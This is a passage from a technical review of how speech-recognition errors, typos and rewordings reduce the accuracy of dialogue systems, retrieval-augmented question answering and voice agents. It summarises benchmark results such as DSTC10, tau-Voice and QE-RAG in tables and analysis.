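| Written text | 18.39 | 16.17 | 73.67% |
| Simulated errors, WER 10% | 19.26 | 15.59 | 66.59% |
| Simulated errors, WER 15% | 19.55 | 15.42 | 65.08% |
| Simulated errors, WER 20% | 19.83 | 15.31 | 63.75% |
| Simulated errors, WER 30% | 20.46 | 14.89 | 59.96% |

At a word error rate (WER) of 30 per cent, the model's accuracy in choosing the right reply fell by 13.71 percentage points, a relative drop of 19 per cent. F1 fell by only 8 per cent, but it was low to begin with. Half of the loss in accuracy had already occurred at a WER of 10 per cent, and the lack of punctuation may explain much of it. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed only the punctuation from otherwise perfect text, accuracy fell by 4 points. Raw transcripts usually have no punctuation, so if the simulated ones had none either, missing punctuation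 would account for more than half of the 7-point loss at a WER of 10 per cent.

In one study, people read 80 of the dialogues aloud and a real speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, with a word error rate (WER) between 10 and 39 per cent per dialogue. Accuracy in choosing replies fell from 76.3 to 65.6 per cent on frequent topics and from 78.6 to 69.4 per cent on rare ones. Simulated errors at a WER of 20 per cent lowered accuracy by about as much, although only about a tenth of the real word substitutions also appeared in the simulated data.

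In one example, a user remarks that something cost "like $110 million", which is "a ton of money". The recogniser transcribed this as "coast like, hungry and 10 medium. That is a tongue off money." The model answered "that is crazy, i wonder if she can eat the food?" It responded to "hungry", "medium" and "tongue" but missed "money", which the recogniser had transcribed correctly.

This result shows sensitivity to wording, not a failure of grounding. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues withheld the texts the crowdworkers had read so that those texts wouldn't confound the results, which left the model with no supplied facts to use or ignore. The model also couldn't use earlier turns to work out the topic. The performance of a system that had both might have dropped less.

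Human raters scored the model's replies to the real transcripts 3.2 out of 5 for appropriateness on frequent topics and 3.6 on rare ones. Versions trained on simulated errors scored about the same. The raters did not score any replies to clean input, so these results don't show how much the errors hurt the replies.

### DSTC10 stage by stage

A benchmark from the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10) includes the knowledge that responses draw on. For *How Robust R U?*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded 107 conversations in which a user asked for tourist information about San Francisco and another person answered from a database and a collection of 15,086 question-and-answer snippets. A speech recogniser transcribed the user's turns with a word error rate of 24.09 per cent. For example, it transcribed "price range" as "pressure engine" and the end of a question about parking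 as "how much parking coast".

As in *Beyond Domain APIs*, the systems had to detect when a turn needed outside knowledge, select the right snippet and write the reply. Kim and colleagues tested a GPT-2 baseline and Knover, a stronger system built by the winners of the previous challenge, DSTC9. Both were trained on written conversations.

| Stage | Measure | System | DSTC9, mostly written | DSTC10, spoken |
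|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | F1 | GPT-2 | 94.6 | 77.2 |
| Detection | F1 | Knover | 96.8 | 76.0 |
| Selection | Right snippet ranked first | GPT-2 | 62.0 | 44.4 |
| Selection | Right snippet ranked first | Knover | 88.7 | 52.6 |
| Generation | BLEU-1 | GPT-2 | 30.3 | 13.4 |
| Generation | BLEU-1 | Knover | 37.3 | 13.0 |

Almost all of GPT-2's detection errors were missed turns. When it flagged a turn as needing knowledge, it was right 98.5 per cent of the time, but it caught only 63.5 per cent of the turns that needed knowledge. A system that misses such a turn treats it as an ordinary database request and does not search for the relevant knowledge snippet.

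The later scores include these misses. The published percentages for GPT-2 fit 104 turns that needed knowledge, of which it flagged 66, plus one false alarm. They also fit a selection score that counts correct choices against both the turns needed and the turns flagged:

$$\text{selection score} = \frac{2 \times 38}{104 + 67} = 44.4\%$$

GPT-2 selected the right snippet for 38 of the 66 turns it detected (58 per cent), compared with about 66 per cent on DSTC9. Missed turns account for roughly two thirds of its drop in selection performance. Knover selected the right snippet for 45 of the 65 turns it detected (69 per cent), compared with 92 per cent on DSTC9, and missed turns account for about half of its larger drop. These figures are rough because they come from only 104 turns.

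The BLEU-1 scores fell by more than half, but the references had also changed, from written replies to spoken ones. For a question about hotel parking, the written reply is "It would cost 25 dollars per day" and the spoken one is "sure okay this hotel charges twenty five dollars per day". Only three of the written reply's seven words appear in the spoken one, and BLEU-1 also penalizes the written reply for being shorter, so it scores 28 even though it is correct.

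### Recognition errors, speaking style and a new city

Besides containing recognition errors, the DSTC10 conversations are looser in style than written ones and are about places in San Francisco, whereas much of the training data was about Cambridge in England. To separate the effect of recognition errors from the other differences, Kim and colleagues also ran the systems on manual transcripts of the same speech.

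The clearest numbers come from a related task, dialogue state tracking, which Qian and colleagues also used when they replaced the names of hotels and restaurants. The measure is F1 on the details the user asked for, such as area or price range.

| Test data | F1 |
|---|---|
| MultiWOZ: written, Cambridge | 90.8 |
| DSTC10: spoken, San Francisco, manual transcripts | 48.6 |
| DSTC10: spoken, San Francisco, automatic transcripts | 43.2 |

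Recognition errors account for only 5.4 of the 47.6 points lost. The other 42.2 points were lost even with perfect transcripts, because of the change of style, the new city or both, and this comparison can't separate those two causes. Comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute the whole loss to speech recognition.

Kim and colleagues found that performance on knowledge detection and selection fell much further than on state tracking when automatic transcripts replaced manual ones. One likely reason is that a state tracker can draw on several turns and can still extract "expensive" from a misrecognized phrase like "expensive pressure engine", while finding a knowledge snippet often depends on one question and the name of one place among 855.

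Kim and colleagues took the speech recogniser's ten candidate transcripts for each turn and treated the turn as needing knowledge if the system flagged any of them. This improved detection a little. But the candidates were so similar that always choosing the best one would have cut the word error rate only from 24.09 to 21.89 per cent.

### What the challenge entries achieved

The teams in the challenge did far better than these baselines. *Knowledge-grounded Task-oriented Dialogue Modeling on Spoken Conversations Track at DSTC10* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports results on a new test set of 783 conversations with a WER of 26.25 per cent. Sixteen teams entered the knowledge task, and crowdworkers rated the best entry from each of the top eight for accuracy and appropriateness.

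| System | Detection F1 | Right snippet first | BLEU-1 | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 79.5 | 45.8 | 11.5 | 2.77 |
| Knover | 76.9 | 49.5 | 12.5 | 2.76 |
| Team B10, first place | 92.3 | 79.3 | 16.2 | 3.42 |
| Team B04, second place | 91.8 | 74.8 | 33.8 | 3.32 |
| Team B08, third place | 91.1 | 71.0 | 40.1 | 3.30 |
| Human replies | | | | 3.53 |

Much of the baselines' loss was therefore avoidable, because the information was still in the transcripts and better systems could find it. The top four teams all trained on extra, artificially varied data, and three of them added a component that tracks which hotel or restaurant the user is talking about.

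The winner had the lowest BLEU-1 of the eight finalists. Team B08 had the highest because it steered its replies towards a spoken style, which brought them closer to the references without making raters prefer them. Across the finalists, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with detection F1, 0.60 with choosing the right snippet and −0.07 with BLEU-1. Eight systems are too few for precise estimates, but a drop in word overlap on this benchmark is clearly weak evidence that the replies were worse.

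### Garbled questions when the right passage is supplied

A misheard question can harm a reply by leading the system to the wrong facts or by making the right facts harder to use. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) isolated the second effect by always supplying the correct passage and garbling only the question. They converted 1,500 written Korean questions to speech, added background noise and gave the transcripts to four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

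Jung and Choi counted wrong characters instead of wrong words because word boundaries in Korean are ambiguous. The models kept roughly 96 per cent of their clean F1 when about 7 per cent of characters were wrong, and between 63 and 71 per cent when half were wrong. Jung and Choi conclude from the similar losses that the transcript had lost information that even a stronger model could not recover. The scores are surprisingly high, probably partly because the passage contains clues to the answer. If a passage is about the calendar of the Qing dynasty and the recogniser turns "Qing dynasty" into "first dynasty", a model can still answer correctly because the passage covers only one dynasty.

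Telling the models that the question might contain recognition errors did not help. The F1 of the two largest models changed by less than one point, and one of the smaller models lost almost four. Skipping the transcript helped more. In the loudest noise, a model that took the audio as input scored 11.2 F1 points higher than a recogniser paired with a similar language model. It was already 3.7 points ahead on clean audio, so the remaining 7.5 points are a better estimate of how much skipping the transcript helps with noise.

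### Garbled questions when the system must search

In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) tested systems that retrieve their own passages. The questions, such as which of two films has the older director, come from three English benchmarks and require combining facts from several documents. They are standalone questions, but a dialogue system that searches for its knowledge faces the same problem.

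Bao turned 3,000 questions into speech in American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents and transcribed them with Whisper, a widely used recogniser. The simplest system retrieved passages similar to the question and had GPT-4o-mini answer from them. The most elaborate also linked documents through a graph of the names they share, and searched up to three times, writing a new query after each step. The table compares F1 for written questions and for the Nigerian-accented voice, which had the most recognition errors. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

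| Benchmark | System | Written | Spoken | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Simple | 61.7 | 51.3 | 10.4 | 16.9% |
| HotpotQA | Elaborate | 73.0 | 58.8 | 14.2 | 19.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Simple | 46.8 | 33.1 | 13.7 | 29.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Elaborate | 64.5 | 45.0 | 19.5 | 30.2% |
| MuSiQue | Simple | 28.2 | 23.9 | 4.3 | 15.2% |
| MuSiQue | Elaborate | 38.1 | 30.9 | 7.2 | 18.9% |

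The elaborate system lost between 36 and 67 per cent more points than the simple one, and Bao concludes that complex retrieval amplifies recognition errors. Much of that difference arises because the elaborate system had a higher clean score to begin with. As a share of the clean score, its loss was only 1 to 4 percentage points larger, and a system with the graph but without repeated searches lost a smaller share than the simple system on two of the three benchmarks. A user with a Nigerian accent would still get better results from the elaborate system on all three.

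Most failures after transcription involved a garbled name. Bao examined questions that a system answered correctly from the written text but not from the transcript, and sorted the recognition errors with simple rules, such as treating a run of capitalised words as a name. A name was corrupted in 87 to 96 per cent of these failures on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 67 to 82 per cent on HotpotQA and 54 to 78 per cent on MuSiQue, depending on the system and accent. These percentages do not measure how often a garbled name causes a failure. Nearly every question in 2WikiMultiHopQA contains names, so the systems probably also answered many questions correctly despite a garbled name.

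One question asks about the film *Hanuman Patal Vijay*, which Whisper transcribed from Nigerian-accented speech as "Honourable Peter Vijay". The simple system named the other film in the question. The graph system without repeated searches still reached the right part of the graph through the word "Vijay" and gave that word as its answer, which earned half marks. With repeated searches, the same system built its next query around "Honourable Peter Vijay", lost the remaining clue and answered incorrectly.

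None of the systems could have recovered the film title from the transcript alone, so their errors don't show that they relied on wording instead of knowledge. Such a transcript is close to a meaning-changing edit, and the best reply may be to ask which film the user meant, which earns no credit under F1.

Two simple repairs closed little of the performance gap between written and spoken questions. Searching with several candidate transcripts closed at most 2.5 per cent of it, and replacing each name with the closest-sounding one in the document collection closed between 4 and 11 per cent.

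Real speech may be harder to transcribe than Bao's synthetic voices. Whisper's WER was 28.9 per cent on 500 recordings of Nigerian speakers, compared with 17.1 per cent on the synthetic Nigerian-accented version of 2WikiMultiHopQA. The recordings were general speech rather than questions, so Bao could measure the error rate but not the accuracy of answers.

### Voice agents on the same tasks as text agents

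Many of the voice agents of 2026 process audio directly, without a separate transcript, but they can still mishear. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark. The agent has to talk to a simulated caller, follow a company's policy and update the company's database, for example to exchange an order. A task counts as complete only if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has given the caller the required information.

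The clean condition uses clear American-accented speech over a phone line. The realistic condition adds background noise, other accents, interruptions and dropped audio.

| Agent | Text | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | | |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | | |
| xAI voice agent | | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI voice agent | | 49% | 35% |
| Google voice agent | | 31% | 26% |

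The gap between GPT-5's 85 per cent and the voice agents' scores reflects more than the effect of speech, because GPT-5 is a different model that can reason for as long as it needs before it answers. The best voice agent on clean speech came within 3 points of GPT-4.1. The drop from clean to realistic speech is a fairer measure because it compares each agent with itself, and it ranged from 5 points for Google to about 14 for OpenAI.

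Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time on the retail tasks. Noise lowered the average completion rate by 4 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and accents by 10. The effect of accents ranged from 1 point for Google to 18 for xAI. But each accent came with its own simulated personality and voice, so some of the effect may not be due to pronunciation.

Annotators looked for the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls. In 43 of them, the task was one that text models had solved but most voice agents failed even on clean speech. In the other 48, most voice agents had completed the task on clean speech but not on realistic speech. Across all 91 calls, the agent misheard something in 26 and reasoned badly in 29. The most common obstacle was confirming the caller's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out,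 and they could not continue without a match in the database.

Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) compared agents that listen directly with pipelines that transcribe speech before a language model reads it in *EVA-Bench*. A French accent lowered task completion by an average of 10 points in the pipelines and caused no significant loss of accuracy in the direct systems. Across seven pipelines, the share of names, codes and dates that the recogniser transcribed correctly had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. The pipelines also used different language models, which may explain part of this correlation.

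These scores are already out of date. Sierra, the company that built the benchmark, says in a later post, *𝜏-voice*, that the best voice agent reached 67 per cent in April 2026, up from 38 per cent when the paper came out. Sierra attributes the jump to a new xAI model that reasons before it acts. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports only 52.1 per cent for the same model in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so the test set-up clearly matters. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now uses a revised benchmark, τ-Voice 2.0, and covers newer models.

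### Checking a name that may be wrong

*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested whether voice agents ask a caller to repeat or spell a name they aren't sure of, as a person would. In each of 200 short calls, an agent had to collect missing details such as a name, address, medication or phone number, and store them exactly. The simulated caller was cooperative, spelled accurately when asked and corrected mistakes that the agent read back.

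A text agent completed all 200 tasks. Four voice configurations, built on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, completed between 14 and 41 per cent under a strict standard that required success on each task in ordinary conditions, in heavy noise and with frequent interruptions. The pooled rate was 60 per cent for dates, 30 per cent for people's names, 8 per cent for email addresses and 2 per cent for medications.

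The agents did notice some of their mistakes. OpenAI's model, at its highest reasoning setting, checked 66 per cent of the details it had misheard and 50 per cent of those it had heard correctly. xAI's checked almost everything. But checking seldom led to a correct result:

| Agent | Details wrong at first | Wrong details checked | Checked errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, highest reasoning | 69% | 66% | 27% |
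| Google | 65% | 64% | 37% |
| xAI | 42% | 94% | 24% |

Of every 100 details, OpenAI's model got 69 wrong at first, checked about 46 of those and repaired about 12. Agents often repeated the error after the caller had corrected it, or invented a new value. They corrected 35 per cent of errors when they both read the value back and asked for its spelling, 26 per cent when they only read it back and 24 per cent when they only asked for the spelling. The agents chose when to use each step, so these differences may partly reflect which errors they tried to fix.

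Agents were also slow to adapt to the speaker. Success rates for the easiest and hardest caller voices differed by 15 to 28 percentage points, depending on the agent, but no agent checked more often with the voice it understood least.

A prompt told the agents exactly when to ask for spelling, read a value back and confirm it. These instructions raised the strict success rate by 14 to 31 percentage points, to between 37 and 54 per cent, and made calls 21 to 28 seconds longer. In calls that collected several details, the share of fully correct calls rose from 64 to 82 per cent when the agent could validate each detail and retry before moving on.

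## Misspelt and reworded questions to retrieval-augmented language models

People who type their questions also make mistakes, and they phrase the same request in different ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches documents for each question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. A misspelt or reworded question can cause the retriever to fetch the wrong text or the generator to misuse the right text.

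When the retriever returns the wrong page, a wrong answer doesn't show that the generator relied on wording instead of knowledge, so researchers have to test the retriever and the generator separately.

### Separating the retriever from the generator

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) scored the retriever on its own and then gave each generator the same questions in three settings.

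| Setting | What the generator receives with the question | What a drop reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | Difficulty in answering from parametric knowledge |
| Oracle | Only the correct documents | Difficulty in using the right text |
| End to end | The five documents that the retriever ranked highest | Both components together |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, used a different design, which crosses clean and misspelt questions with the documents that each version retrieves. Let $F(q, D)$ be the average answer score for question $q$ with documents $D$, let $D(q)$ be the documents retrieved for $q$, and let $q'$ be the misspelt question. Then

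$$F(q, D(q)) - F(q', D(q')) = \underbrace{F(q, D(q)) - F(q, D(q'))}_{\text{loss from worse documents}} + \underbrace{F(q, D(q')) - F(q', D(q'))}_{\text{loss from a worse question}}$$

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2 on all four combinations of a clean or misspelt question with the documents retrieved for either version. Replacing either the misspelt question or its documents with the clean version improved the answers, and replacing both gave the best results. The share of the improvement due to each replacement depends on which is made first, because a well-spelt question may help little once the generator has the right page.

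Their benchmark misspells only 20 or 40 per cent of the questions, so its average scores understate the harm to the questions affected. If misspelling lowers the score on each affected question by 10 points, the average falls by only 2 points when 20 per cent of the questions are misspelt.

### What the retrievers lost

Perçin and colleagues used about 1,500 questions from each of two general datasets and 378 from BioASQ, a biomedical one. The general datasets were Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, and HotpotQA, which Bao also used. The researchers edited each question in five ways and made five versions of each edit. For "when does the cannes film festival take place", the edits were:

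- redundancy, where GPT-4o added a long description of the festival and the city of Cannes
- formal tone ("When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?")
- ambiguity ("When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?")
- typos in 10 per cent of the words, using neighbouring keys ("take plac")
- typos in 25 per cent of the words ("takr place")

In short questions, even the higher typo rate produces only one or two mistyped words. The ambiguous versions do not always keep the question's meaning. For instance, one kind replaces "rapper" with "artist", which may make a different answer correct.

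The retrievers were of two kinds. BM25, a keyword method, scores a document $d$ by adding up a value for each question word $t$ that the document contains:

$$s(q, d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t, d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(t, d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, $f(t, d)$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $|d|/\text{avgdl}$ is the document's length relative to the average, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. In "Who directed the film Titanc?", the misspelt title occurs in almost no document, so it adds nothing to the score of the *Titanic* page, and the remaining words match the pages of thousands of films. An embedding retriever instead turns the question and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the question's. A typo changes the question's vector, but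 the misspelt word still contributes to it.

The table compares the Recall@5 of BM25 and BGE, an embedding retriever. Recall@5 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first five results. The last five columns show the share of the clean score lost with each edit, calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | Retriever | Clean Recall@5 | Redundancy | Formal tone | Ambiguity | Typos, 10% | Typos, 25% |
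|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 7% | 3% | 10% | 12% | 34% |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 26% | 11% | 19% | 11% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.6 | 15% | 5% | 20% | 23% | 47% |
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9 | 34% | 9% | 34% | 28% | 52% |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.1 | 8% | 3% | 16% | 16% | 23% |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2 | 45% | 16% | 26% | 21% | 34% |

Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword methods cope better with typos and embedding methods with redundant text. The finding on redundant text holds on all three datasets. Every extra word in a BM25 query raises the score of documents that contain it, including irrelevant ones. On BioASQ, BM25 scored 9 points above BGE on the original questions but 8 points below it when the questions contained redundant text. The finding on typos holds clearly only on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, typos lowered BM25's score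 by fewer points than BGE's but by a larger percentage, because BM25's original score was much lower. On BioASQ, BM25 lost more than BGE in both points and percentage.

### Spelling, synonyms and paraphrase

Newer embedding retrievers, many of them built on large language models, handle typos better than synonyms. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested eight embedding retrievers but not the keyword method BM25. They took most of their query edits from *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (2021), which found that some rewordings hurt transformer-based retrievers more than keyword methods. They measured performance with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

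On MS MARCO, a set of short questions from the Bing search engine, misspelling one word cut the score of Contriever, an older model, by about 42 per cent. The scores of three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models fell by only 6 to 12 per cent. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered all the models' scores by 22 to 27 per cent, and paraphrasing lowered them by 13 to 20 per cent.

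Some synonym losses probably come from poor synonyms, as in the DuConv tests. One example changes "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". Li and colleagues also suggest that question length matters. The loss from paraphrasing was only about 3 per cent on HotpotQA, where questions average 17.6 words, compared with 6.0 on MS MARCO. A longer question has more words left to identify the topic when one changes.

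The effect of synonyms can also vary between models. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, replaced one to three words with synonyms in long questions that require reasoning. The score of ReasonIR, a retriever trained for such questions, fell from 24.1 to 18.7, while the score of GTE-Qwen2, a general-purpose model, rose from 23.3 to 24.5. The researchers suspect that training on carefully structured questions made ReasonIR sensitive to unusual wording.

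*Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) directly compares keyword and embedding methods on reworded questions. Its keyword method, SPLADE, uses a neural network to weight each word. The table gives nDCG@10 and its change from the original wording.

| Wording of the question | SPLADE (keyword) | Embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| Conversational | 0.704 (−2.3%) | 0.690 (−11.6%) |
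| Semi-technical | 0.618 (−14.2%) | 0.703 (−9.9%) |
| Keyword-heavy | 0.732 (+1.6%) | 0.804 (+3.0%) |

Neither method was consistently more robust. Conversational phrasing barely hurt the keyword method, perhaps because it kept the important medical terms, but semi-technical rewording hurt it more.

Exact terms also explain the results of *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a test on business documents in which many wrong documents closely resemble the right ones. BM25 kept its lead on about 150 paraphrased questions, scoring 63.9 per cent against 51.8 for an embedding retriever, but these scores do not measure how much paraphrasing lowered either method's performance.

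### Generators with and without the right documents

Perçin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and counted an answer as right if it contained the expected phrase. Typos hurt the models most in the closed-book setting, where they had to answer from memory and their scores dropped by a large amount. With the correct documents, the models mostly recovered, especially when the typos affected only 10 per cent of the words.

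One likely reason is that the documents help the model correct the question. A model asked about "Titanc" can read the correct title if it also has the *Titanic* page. Jung and Choi found that models were similarly resilient to garbled Korean questions when the right passage was always supplied.

This recovery is weak evidence that the models understood the question, because a model can find the answer on a page that names only one director without understanding what was asked. The oracle test contains no meaning-changing edits, so it can't show whether a model recovered the title or ignored it.

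Making questions ambiguous lowered scores on all the datasets, both without documents (closed-book) and with the correct ones (oracle), though some of these drops may be appropriate, since the edits can change the question. Redundant text had little effect on the general datasets but caused severe drops on BioASQ in both settings. Robustness without documents didn't predict performance with them. Mistral's closed-book results varied between datasets, but it was the best model in the oracle setting.

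### Which component causes the loss

When models answered Natural Questions with retrieved documents, changes in answer quality were more closely related to changes in the retriever's performance than to changes in the generator's. Perçin and colleagues measured how much each edit changed a question's score for the retriever, for the generator in two separate tests, and for the whole system, then correlated the changes. For BGE paired with Llama, the correlation between the retriever's changes and the whole system's on Natural Questions was 0.27 to 0.40, depending on the edit, compared with 0.03 to 0.16 for the generator tests.

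On BioASQ, the cause of the system's changes in performance depended on the type of edit. For typos, the system's changes correlated more strongly with the retriever's (0.21 and 0.23) than with the generator's (0.04 to 0.12). For redundancy and ambiguity, the system's changes correlated most strongly with the oracle results (0.35 and 0.33) and only weakly with the retriever's (0.05 and 0.15). Fixing only the retriever would therefore help users who mistype but not those who write long, redundant questions.

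None of these correlations is strong. The retriever has the larger measured influence, but even its correlation, the highest at 0.40, accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in the system's changes ($0.40^2 = 0.16$).

A RAG system can be less robust than a model that answers from memory because its retriever is fragile. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on questions that were misspelt, more polite, less formal, harder to read, or machine-translated into Afrikaans and back. On PopQA, the RAG systems lost 22.5 per cent of their score on average, compared with 10.8 per cent for the models alone.

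This is consistent with the recovery that Perçin and colleagues found, because their oracle setting guarantees the right documents and a real retriever does not. Users may still be better off with retrieval, since a system that starts with a higher score can lose a larger share of it and still score higher.

Cao and colleagues checked 250 rewritten questions by hand and found that 94.7 per cent still had the same answer. Some rewrites, however, changed a key word, as when translation turned the name of the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey". On average, round-trip translation lowered the retrievers' Recall@5 by 19.6 per cent and typos lowered it by 18.5 per cent, but polite rewording lowered it by only 6.5 per cent. A request that opens with "Would you be so kind" still contains the words that identify the topic.

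### Systems that choose when to search

In adaptive RAG, the model decides whether to search, and often searches several times for one question. Rewording a question can therefore change whether the model searches as well as the results. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems. DRAGIN searches when the probabilities of the model's next words suggest it is uncertain. Search-o1 lets the model write search queries while it reasons. They ran each system on Llama 3.1 8B and on QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers.

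Jang and colleagues took 500 questions from each of six datasets and had GPT-5-mini or a software tool produce six versions of each question: informal, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelt and ungrammatical. Twelve volunteers also rewrote 100 questions from each dataset in their own words, with two rewrites per question.

The human rewrites changed QwQ-32B's decision to search in up to 55 per cent of cases. That figure counts questions where at least one of the two rewrites changed the decision, so the rate for a single rewrite is lower, about 33 per cent if the two were independent ($1 - \sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.33$). On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the rate was still 45 per cent when the model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

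A changed decision is not necessarily wrong. An unnecessary search may be harmless, and the serious error is skipping a search that the model needed. Misspelt questions were among the most likely to lead to this error, but it occurred in at most 9.4 per cent of cases.

Accuracy still fell sharply in several conditions. These are the percentages of correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA with BM25 as the retriever, averaged over three runs:

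| System | Original | Command | Informal | Misspelt | Human rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN, Llama | 41.0 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| DRAGIN, QwQ | 31.8 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 22.8 |
| Search-o1, Llama | 20.6 | 25.9 | 21.0 | 17.3 | 13.5 |
| Search-o1, QwQ | 62.2 | 63.7 | 59.4 | 49.0 | 57.5 |

Misspelling the questions lowered the best system's score by 13 points, about a fifth of its clean score, while DRAGIN with Llama lost almost half of its score. The misspellings were heavy. In one example, "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri", five of the ten words are wrong. Turning questions into commands changed scores little, and raised the score of Search-o1 with Llama.

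The human rewrites are harder to interpret because they cover only a fifth of the questions and can change a question's meaning. Jang and colleagues describe them as preserving meaning, but their instructions allowed volunteers to drop or add information as long as the answer stayed the same. One original question asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier. The rewrite, "Who was born first director of" the two films, calls for a person's name. Scoring checks for the original answer, a film title, so a model that correctly named only the director would be marked wrong.

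That example also shows how a small change can affect later searches. For both versions of the question, QwQ's first two queries were almost the same and found useful documents. By the fourth query, QwQ was searching for a "korean movie director" when given the human rewrite, and it found nothing useful. Across the human rewrites, searches failed more often when the model's intermediate queries differed more from the original ones, though the correlation was modest (−0.35).

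Rewording made the number of searches for individual questions unpredictable without raising the total much. For Search-o1 with QwQ on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the number of searches per question changed by an average of 78 to 88 per cent, depending on the edit. This average ignores the direction of the change, so if one question goes from two searches to four and another from four to two, the average change is 75 per cent but the total stays the same. When Contriever replaced BM25 as the retriever, the system averaged 4.9 searches for the original questions, 4.4 for the misspelt ones and 5.0 for the human rewrites. Some variation would occur even without rewording, because the models chose their words partly at random in these runs.

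### Single questions and conversations

All of these tests use single, complete questions, with no earlier turns from which a system could recover a damaged word. Jang and colleagues note that their benchmark does not cover follow-up questions. In a conversation, a user who types "Titanc" may have spelt the title correctly earlier, and a system that searches with the whole dialogue context could still find the right page. The losses measured on single questions may therefore overstate the harm to a dialogue system.

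Tests on single questions may understate how much misspelling and rewording harm dialogue systems. A follow-up such as "Who directed it?" contains no title, so the system must take the title from an earlier turn, and one misspelling there could spoil several later searches. Follow-ups also tend to be short, and Li and colleagues found in their tests that rewording did more damage to short questions than to long ones. When users reveal a request over several turns, the system must also decide which turns to use in its search.

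The oracle setting is the closest match to DuConv, where each sample comes with its relevant triples. The recovery in that setting suggests that current models would lose less than BART+Know did when only the user's words are damaged. The scores are not directly comparable, though, because the oracle setting counts an answer as right if it contains the expected phrase, while BLEU-1 compares every word of the reply with a human's.

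## Simulated conversations with noisy or piecemeal users

To test how systems cope in live exchanges, researchers have a second language model play the user, as Ray and colleagues did with the callers in τ-Voice. The simulated user has a goal and some facts, and writes each turn after reading the assistant's last reply. The researchers make this user vague, contradictory or slow to give details, then run the same task with a clear user for comparison. Unlike in tests on fixed, corrupted transcripts, the assistant can ask about an unclear request, and an early mistake can spoil the rest of the conversation.

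The drawback is that the users are artificial. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

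According to *MirrorBench* (2026), simulated users can also write too much, slip out of the user's role and pursue their goal inconsistently. The paper cites a study in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, but only for maths tutoring and document writing. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that direct comparisons with real users are still scarce. As on DuConv, drops in score are more reliable than raw scores, unless the added noise changes how the simulator behaves, for example by making it write longer messages that happen to help the assistant.

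### One question in several pieces

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, simulated users who reveal a question one clue at a time. They started from 750 questions that require facts from several documents, such as which of the films *Ethnic Notions* and *Gordon of Ghost City* has the older director. GPT-4o-mini split each question into clues, and people reviewed every set. For the film question, the user first asks which of two films has the older director, then names one film, and then the other. GPT-4o-mini also played the user and reworded each clue to fit the conversation.

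| Condition | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| FULL | The original question in one turn |
| CONCAT | All the clues in one turn |
| SHARDED | One clue per turn, with a search and a reply after each |

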